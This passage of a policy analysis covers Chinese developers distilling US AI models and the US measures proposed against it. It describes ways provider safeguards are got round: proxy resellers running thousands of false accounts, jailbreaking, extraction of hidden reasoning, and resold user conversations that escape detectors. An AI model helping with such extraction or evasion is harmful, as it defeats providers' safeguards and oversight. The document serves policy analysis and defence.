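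All the information about the safeguards comes from anonymous sources, one for each company. People close to a delayed project may prefer to blame American restrictions for the delay. But both sources were in effect confirming that their companies depend on distillation, which makes their accounts more credible because the companies have good reason to deny it. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

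Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which Constantin calls a stopgap, on 23 November, three days before the report. Z.ai says a new design lets this smaller model match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, and if it holds for hacking, the delay to GLM-5.5 may hardly affect the cyber lag. The delay matters much more if GLM-5.4 is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

Moonshot's case is stronger evidence that the safeguards had some effect, since the company reportedly changed its behaviour. But it switched to other models, and may have done so partly because they had improved. Reuters' source said Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive for distillation. Google also has defences. It has reported a campaign of 100,000 queries against Gemini, and it had already blocked one way of extracting hidden reasoning when Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments, while the same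 approach still worked on the Claude and GPT models they tested. Developers look for the model with the best combination of skill and access, so better defences at one provider affect which model they choose but do not necessarily end the distillation.

### Restricting the strongest models to vetted users

A company can also limit its best model to selected users. Anthropic has done this with Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and in September it said it had seen no distillation attempts against either. Over the same period, it counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone with its publicly available models. A small group of known customers is much easier to monitor, and a reseller can't open thousands of accounts when each one needs individual approval.

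The contrast is striking, but the comparison is uncontrolled. Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed, and Chinese developers may not have tried very hard while other strong models were easier to access. GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos Preview, was almost as good at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview four months later despite the restrictions, though Z.ai might have come closer, or got there sooner, if it had trained on Mythos Preview's outputs.

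Anthropic's report also casts some doubt on the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. It mentions a single distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only one it describes is Z.ai's failed attempt to collect Fable's hacking skill. The requests that Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus models. American officials may have evidence about K3 that isn't in the report.

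Restricting access harms honest users more than any other defence does, since most of them get no access. This is a serious loss for security work, because the maintainers of small open-source projects need to find their own flaws and may be the last to get approval. Restriction also becomes less effective once the company sells a similar model to everyone. Anthropic announced Fable 5 for general use alongside Mythos 5, and relied on safeguards against hacking requests to keep ordinary customers from using Fable's hacking ability.

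### Holding back security skill alone

Those safeguards are a narrower defence, withholding answers about one subject instead of making every answer harder to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues are sceptical of general defences on individual answers, but consider this a sensible trade-off for hacking. Z.ai's reported switch from Fable to less guarded models is the main evidence that such safeguards work, but it also shows that a subject filter needs to cover every model with the skill, including older models and those of competitors.

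The CyberForge experiment roughly indicates how much a developer would lose to a complete filter. Training Gemma on its own successful traces produced nearly half the improvement that training it on GPT-5.4-mini's did. With a complete filter, the developer would therefore have lost a little over half the improvement, though reinforcement learning might have recovered some of that.

A filter also doesn't stop a model from gaining cyber skill through ordinary programming answers. If much of the skill comes that way, as Anthropic believes, the provider would have to restrict coding help, its most valuable product, to prevent this. Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at exploitation, so a filter may delay skill at exploitation more than skill at reading code and finding simple flaws.

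Attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions, so a filter strict enough to hinder Z.ai also hinders defenders. Vetted access can restore those answers for some defenders, but others will use an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did in July.

### Sources that restrictions don't reach

A ban blocks new requests, but a developer keeps any text it has already saved. A developer can also buy the text from others, as SenseTime allegedly did. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to record customers' prompts and the models' replies. Detectors look for repetitive prompts aimed at one skill, a pattern these conversations lack because they come from real people doing varied work.

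Buyers of resold conversations can't choose the questions. Most programmers ask about ordinary software, so few of the records are likely to contain solved security challenges. The text also becomes less useful as frontier models improve. Restrictions are most disruptive when the developer needs continuous access to the teacher model, for example to grade each new round of a student model's attempts, which stored text can't do.

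Developers can distill from an open-weight teacher without an account. But a distillation cascade helps the developer of the best open-weight model less, because there is no stronger open model to use as a teacher.

That developer can still train by reinforcement learning on security tasks with automatic checks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. This takes more computing power without a stronger model's solutions to start from, so limits on distillation slow a developer more when chips are also scarce. The effects of the two American measures on the November delays are hard to separate, because a company that has lost some access to Claude needs more of the overseas computing that the new rule restricts.

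## United States proposals against distillation by Chinese developers

The overseas computing rule is the only new American measure that already restricts Chinese developers. It limits their use of advanced chips but not their use of American models' outputs. The measures aimed at distillation are a White House memorandum without penalties and a group of bills, none of which had become law by mid-November 2026.

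### The legal status of distillation

No American statute forbids distillation as such, though people often write as if one did. International Business Times' *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech To Build AI Models* (2026) quotes an analysis in which the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and described distillation as a way to steal model weights. But distillation collects a model's answers, not its weights. Collecting answers is much harder to fit into existing law than copying weights, which would clearly be trade-secret theft.

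Breach of contract is the easiest claim to state, but the provider would first have to prove who was behind the false accounts. It would then have to show a loss, even though the customer usually paid for the answers. Finally, it would have to collect damages from a company in China, where courts seldom enforce American judgments. A developer that bought transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

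Copyright does little to help providers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author, so most of what Claude writes probably has no copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it. A copyright lawsuit would also be awkward, because American AI companies have defended their own training on other people's text as fair use.

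The Defend Trade Secrets Act bars people from using improper means to get information that its owner keeps secret. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A model's ordinary answers are hardly secret, since any customer can buy them. Its hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify as a trade secret because providers try to conceal it, so OpenAI's allegations against Moonshot might support a stronger claim than most of Anthropic's.

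The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law against hacking, covers access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may use a computer system doesn't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling probably protects a paying customer who trains a model on the answers, but it gives much less protection to someone who returns under a false name after a ban. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) concludes that neither statute is likely to be enough against coordinated campaigns with state connections.

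Export controls cover goods, software and technology, and an answer to a programming question doesn't clearly belong to any of these. The Commerce Department's order in June that made Anthropic withdraw two models suggests the department thinks export controls can sometimes cover access to a model. But that order took the models away from every customer, so a similar order would be too broad a way to stop a few companies from distilling.

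### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios sent federal departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Its central accusation, as quoted by Asia Times, is that foreign entities, mostly in China, used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking to extract capabilities from American models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), Kratsios acknowledged that the distilled models don't fully replicate the originals, though they perform comparably on some benchmarks at lower cost.

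The memorandum commits the government to sharing information about campaigns with American AI companies, helping them coordinate, working with them on best practices, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It took effect immediately, but it directs only the government's own work and creates no offence or penalty. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms and further policy on the connection between distillation and access to chips.

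The United States began with diplomacy. The State Department told its diplomats on 24 April to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Next Web noted that President Trump was due to meet President Xi three weeks after the memorandum. In June Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. NSPM-11 also orders them to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

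Information sharing is the commitment most likely to lengthen the cyber lag. A provider sees only its own traffic, but an intelligence agency might know which proxy reseller works for which developer. With that knowledge, Anthropic could close accounts near the start of a campaign instead of after millions of exchanges. The gain might be brief, because developers can replace accounts, as Alibaba allegedly did soon after losing its first pool of accounts.

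Antitrust law also makes it harder for companies to coordinate, because it restricts what competitors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may tell each other. Bloomberg reported in April that the three companies shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. Just Security argues that courts would probably accept narrow sharing, such as signs of a network of false accounts, but that cautious company lawyers will resist it until the government confirms that it is legal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a similar statement about sharing cyber security information in 2014.

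In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides proposed a bill that would exempt joint responses to distillation from antitrust law. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

### The House and Senate bills

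Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill was not yet law on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim introduced the Senate's version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), on 5 August, after the release of Kimi K3. Two days earlier, Fedasiuk (2026) had written in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the model's release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. According to the Senate's record of the bill, it went to the Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, is a cosponsor.

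Both bills would give the government 180 days to identify foreign entities that have carried out "model extraction attacks" on American closed models, or that sell the accounts used in the attacks. The attackers' names would go on a public list. Both bills provide for two penalties. The first is placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. The second is a freeze on any property under American jurisdiction, under a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

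| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Department that publishes the attackers' names | State | Commerce |
| Entity List | a government committee votes on whether to add the entities | Commerce must add each one |
| Conduct that can lead to listing | attacks after the first assessment | earlier and later attacks |
| Freezing property | the President may do so | the President must do so |
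| Way out | the President can simply decline | the President certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest |

Under the House bill, the assessment is due 180 days after the bill becomes law, and the committee's first vote is due at 210 days. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, the bill's timing rule could limit that vote to 30 days of conduct. None of the campaigns that Anthropic has reported so far would count, though the President could still freeze the property of the companies behind them.

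The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) says the Senate bill would "authorize" penalties, but the bill's text requires them. Just Security, discussing the House bill, argues that a President can bargain with penalties only if he is free to delay them or make them depend on the other side's behaviour. By that reasoning, the Senate bill would weaken his bargaining position, although its waiver would restore some of that freedom. Mandatory penalties might still deter companies more, because the President would have to justify not imposing them.

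The two bills define an extraction attack in almost the same way, as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. To qualify, the extraction need only get round access controls, use fraudulent credentials or break terms that forbid such training. The definition therefore covers a customer who registers openly but breaks those terms, as well as a company with 25,000 false accounts.

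The House bill refers to "querying" the model and the Senate bill to "extraction", a difference that could affect who is covered. SenseTime allegedly bought other people's conversations with Claude and so needed no queries of its own. "Extraction" is therefore the safer word if Congress wants to cover data buyers. Neither bill clearly covers a developer that trains on the answers of an open-weight model further down a distillation cascade. Just Security cites an analysis which found that skills spread from a few Chinese laboratories to others through published methods and open weights, and that controls on named companies can't easily reach this spread.

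Both bills are also slow compared with the cyber lag. The 210 days allowed for the first Entity List decisions are about 6.9 months, near the top of AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. If the BLADE Act became law on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Department could wait until 30 July to list anyone. By then, at the present pace, open-weight models would have roughly matched the closed models on sale when the Act became law. The penalties could lengthen the lag for later models, but only if they changed developers' later behaviour.

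A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, sponsored by Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, relies on prevention. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 22 October 2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for stopping distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. Voluntary standards can't punish anyone, but they could help providers with weaker defences than Anthropic's, which is useful if developers move to whichever model is easiest to copy.

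### The Entity List and overseas computing

The Commerce Department could add Chinese developers to the Entity List without a new law. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). But by mid-October the department had listed none of the six for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

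One of the six, Z.ai, was already on the list, so the threat of a listing can't deter it. The department added the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The listing may have slowed Z.ai down, but it didn't stop the company from releasing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 or, if Anthropic is right, from collecting Claude's answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve customers in China, so a listing would do little more to limit a developer's access to their models. But it could have some indirect effect. Just Security expects American cloud companies and services that relay requests to models to screen their customers more carefully for links to listed developers, which might hinder proxy resellers.

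American controls have long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but since an advisory opinion in 2009 the Commerce Department had treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore rent access abroad to chips it couldn't buy. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) notes that the department issued a rule on such remote access in November.

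Restricting Chinese developers' access to overseas computing is the measure most likely to lengthen the cyber lag, because it takes effect before a model exists. Reuters' sources expected the loss of that computing to delay GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model by much longer than the safeguards against distillation had. It would slow every kind of training, including the reinforcement learning that a developer needs whether or not it has Claude's answers.

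Distillation can make up for only part of the loss. If the rule turned a tenfold shortage of computing power into a twentyfold one, a threefold saving from distillation would cover 37% of the shortage on a logarithmic scale, down from 48%. Chinese developers would have a stronger motive to distil, but they would be further behind even with distillation.

The rule doesn't affect chips that are already in China. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. (Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.) Developers with access to such chips would lose less under the rule than those that rent chips abroad.

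### Restrictions on using Chinese models

Other proposals would restrict American users of Chinese models rather than the developers. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on companies that have adopted Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Their non-binding recommendations are to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

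Zhou describes two proposals that would turn part of this into law. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban the models of ten named Chinese developers from the Defense Department. It would also ban derivative models, including any trained substantially on a banned model's outputs, so the Pentagon would have to find out which models' outputs an American model had been trained on. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the House had passed its own version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's.

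None of this can lengthen the cyber lag, because attackers don't follow government purchasing rules. The rules might protect agencies from hidden flaws in the models or from dependence on Chinese suppliers, which are separate concerns. They could also harm defence somewhat, since contractors would lose models that will work on exploits during an attack, as GLM-5.2 did at Hugging Face.

| Measure | Status | What it acts on | Effect on the cyber lag |
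|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | in force, no penalties | access to closed models | slightly longer, if shared warnings stop campaigns sooner |
| Antitrust exemption | proposed | access | slightly longer, if companies share account data faster |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | proposed in October | access | slightly longer, if weaker providers adopt the standards |
| House distillation bill | approved by committee | access, through later penalties | longer only if the threat deters |
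| BLADE Act | referred to committee | access, through later penalties | longer only if the threat deters |
| Overseas computing rule | in force since 19 November | computing power | probably longer |
| House chairs' report, FIREWALL Act, section 1651 | recommendations and bills | adoption of published weights | none |

### Would penalties deter distillation?

Just Security makes the main argument for penalties, which is that Chinese developers gain a great deal from distillation and risk almost nothing, since a private company can only close their accounts. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the House bill, adds that distillation lets China get around the chip controls by copying American models instead of training its own. The claim that copying replaces training goes too far, since Kimi K3 itself needed an enormous amount of training, but penalties and chip controls do support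 each other.

Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind for "5 to 10% of the spend". That would be a ten- to twentyfold saving, well above the several-fold saving in computing power that Epoch AI considers possible, and he cites no evidence for it. Developers who are behind also save money by reading published research, which none of these bills would stop.

Whitesides makes the weaker claim that every month gained gives more time to build safeguards. This is the best argument for acting even if distillation is only one cause of the short lag. But the gain could be small. OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing safeguards may have delayed Z.ai by only a couple of weeks, and a threat of sanctions would have to change Z.ai's behaviour considerably to add a month.

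Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has a lot to lose from sanctions that freeze its property and dealings in the United States. A small, privately owned company such as DeepSeek probably has much less there. A freeze could also stop American customers from paying for Moonshot's or Z.ai's own services, but anyone who already had the weights of their models could keep running them.

David Sacks has suggested that good technical defences reduce the need for government action. Zhou reports that Anthropic's newest measures, described in October, cut the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99% and led to bans on tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic also put its detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest accounts if that rate applies to accounts. Anthropic doesn't think its defences are enough, because developers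 can move to less protected services. That supports common standards for providers more than sanctions.

### Evidence and the harm to others

Maldonado supports the House bill but wants to change it before it passes. She first objects that the definition relies on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often, and forbid some things that pose no security risk. She would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would still cover nearly everything Anthropic and OpenAI have alleged, so the government would lose little by accepting this limit.

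Her second objection is that the public might see a developer's name and no evidence to support it. The public list would probably depend on what AI companies tell the government, and both bills forbid publishing a company's confidential information without its permission. The September advisory's list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled contained dates that can't be right, and mistakes like that would matter much more if they led to frozen property. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name.

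Just Security expects the assessment to improve the evidence. Outsiders can't currently tell how important distillation is to any particular developer, and a government inquiry with access to intelligence might find out. This is a good reason to pass the bills' assessment requirement, whatever Congress decides about the penalties. But both bills require the government only to study methods and the consequences for the economy and national security, not to estimate how much a developer's model improved.

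The bills would also let officials infer a customer's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of requests, and from whether they focus on particular skills. Ordinary benchmarking shortly before a launch could fit that description, so officials would need a way to distinguish it from collecting training data.

Both bills could also affect researchers, because they treat any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as a person or entity of concern, whatever country they live in. A European university team that trained a small model on Claude's answers without permission, to test a defence, could meet the definition. The government would be unlikely to sanction such a team, but the university's lawyers might stop the project anyway. Maldonado asks for explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing.

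Ordinary users in China get partial protection. A service would not count as a "fraudulent account network provider" just for helping people reach the internet for free expression. But the term would cover a reseller that knowingly sold Claude accounts to programmers in Shanghai, even if none of the programmers trained a model. Programmers and distillers use the same resellers, so closing a reseller would cut off both groups.

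Just Security expects asset freezes to hurt American companies too, by affecting payments, hosting and licences and raising difficult questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open weights. It recommends that the government issue licences and allow time to wind down existing arrangements.

### Double standards and protection from competition

Johnson notes that American AI companies face several lawsuits from artists, media organisations and others who say the companies trained on their work without permission. Critics question why a company may train on a novelist's work but forbid others to train on its model's answers. False accounts and hidden resellers give lawmakers a separate reason to act, since people can object to fraud regardless of who they think owns a model's answers. The critics' objection is much stronger against the clause that covers a breach of terms alone.

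The American government may also want to use training to get around a model's restrictions. Maldonado points out that the Defense Department wants to buy models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military use, and that commercial models in recent research refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military questions. She considers such training different from fraud because the government buys or licenses the models, but she wants Congress to state the difference in the law.

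Restrictions could also shield the leading companies from competition. In July, Anthropic cited unauthorised distillation by its Chinese competitors when it called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). An antitrust exemption would give the largest providers more power to decide jointly who may use their models. An exemption limited to account data would carry less of this risk than one that let them agree on prices or terms.

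Many American start-ups compete by building on Chinese open-weight models. A freeze or a purchasing ban could seriously hurt them, even though the bills' supporters can answer that the penalties apply only to foreign entities and so still let American start-ups compete. The proposal to build up American open models would help only once those models were as good as the Chinese ones.

Restricting distillation would also leave open another source of training material. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American companies sell AI training data to Chinese laboratories, and argues that existing law could stop the sales. Chinese developers told Xu that they distil because good data is scarce at home. If they can buy good data in the United States, restricting only distillation may lead more of them to do so.

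### China's response

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July, after American officials reportedly considered investigations and sanctions. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the approach "AI hegemony" and said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. The spokesperson threatened "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed China's interests, without specifying any. The ministry repeated its threat of countermeasures in September.

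The claim that there is no legal basis is partly right, because American law doesn't clearly forbid distillation, but the claim doesn't answer the allegations of fraud. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard because, it said, many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. Some have, including Nvidia, whose researchers published their results from training on DeepSeek's answers. But DeepSeek explicitly permits this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it, so the comparison helps defend distillation as a technique but doesn't justify taking answers without permission.

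A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American measures as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's progress and especially its open-source models. The measures against adoption fit this reading better than those against extraction. A purchasing ban would apply to a Chinese model even if its developer had never used Claude, while the BLADE Act would apply even to a developer that kept its weights secret.

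China's Commerce Ministry also said that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. None of the American proposals could stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. The Chinese government could, but in July the ministry was citing the models' popularity as an argument against sanctions.
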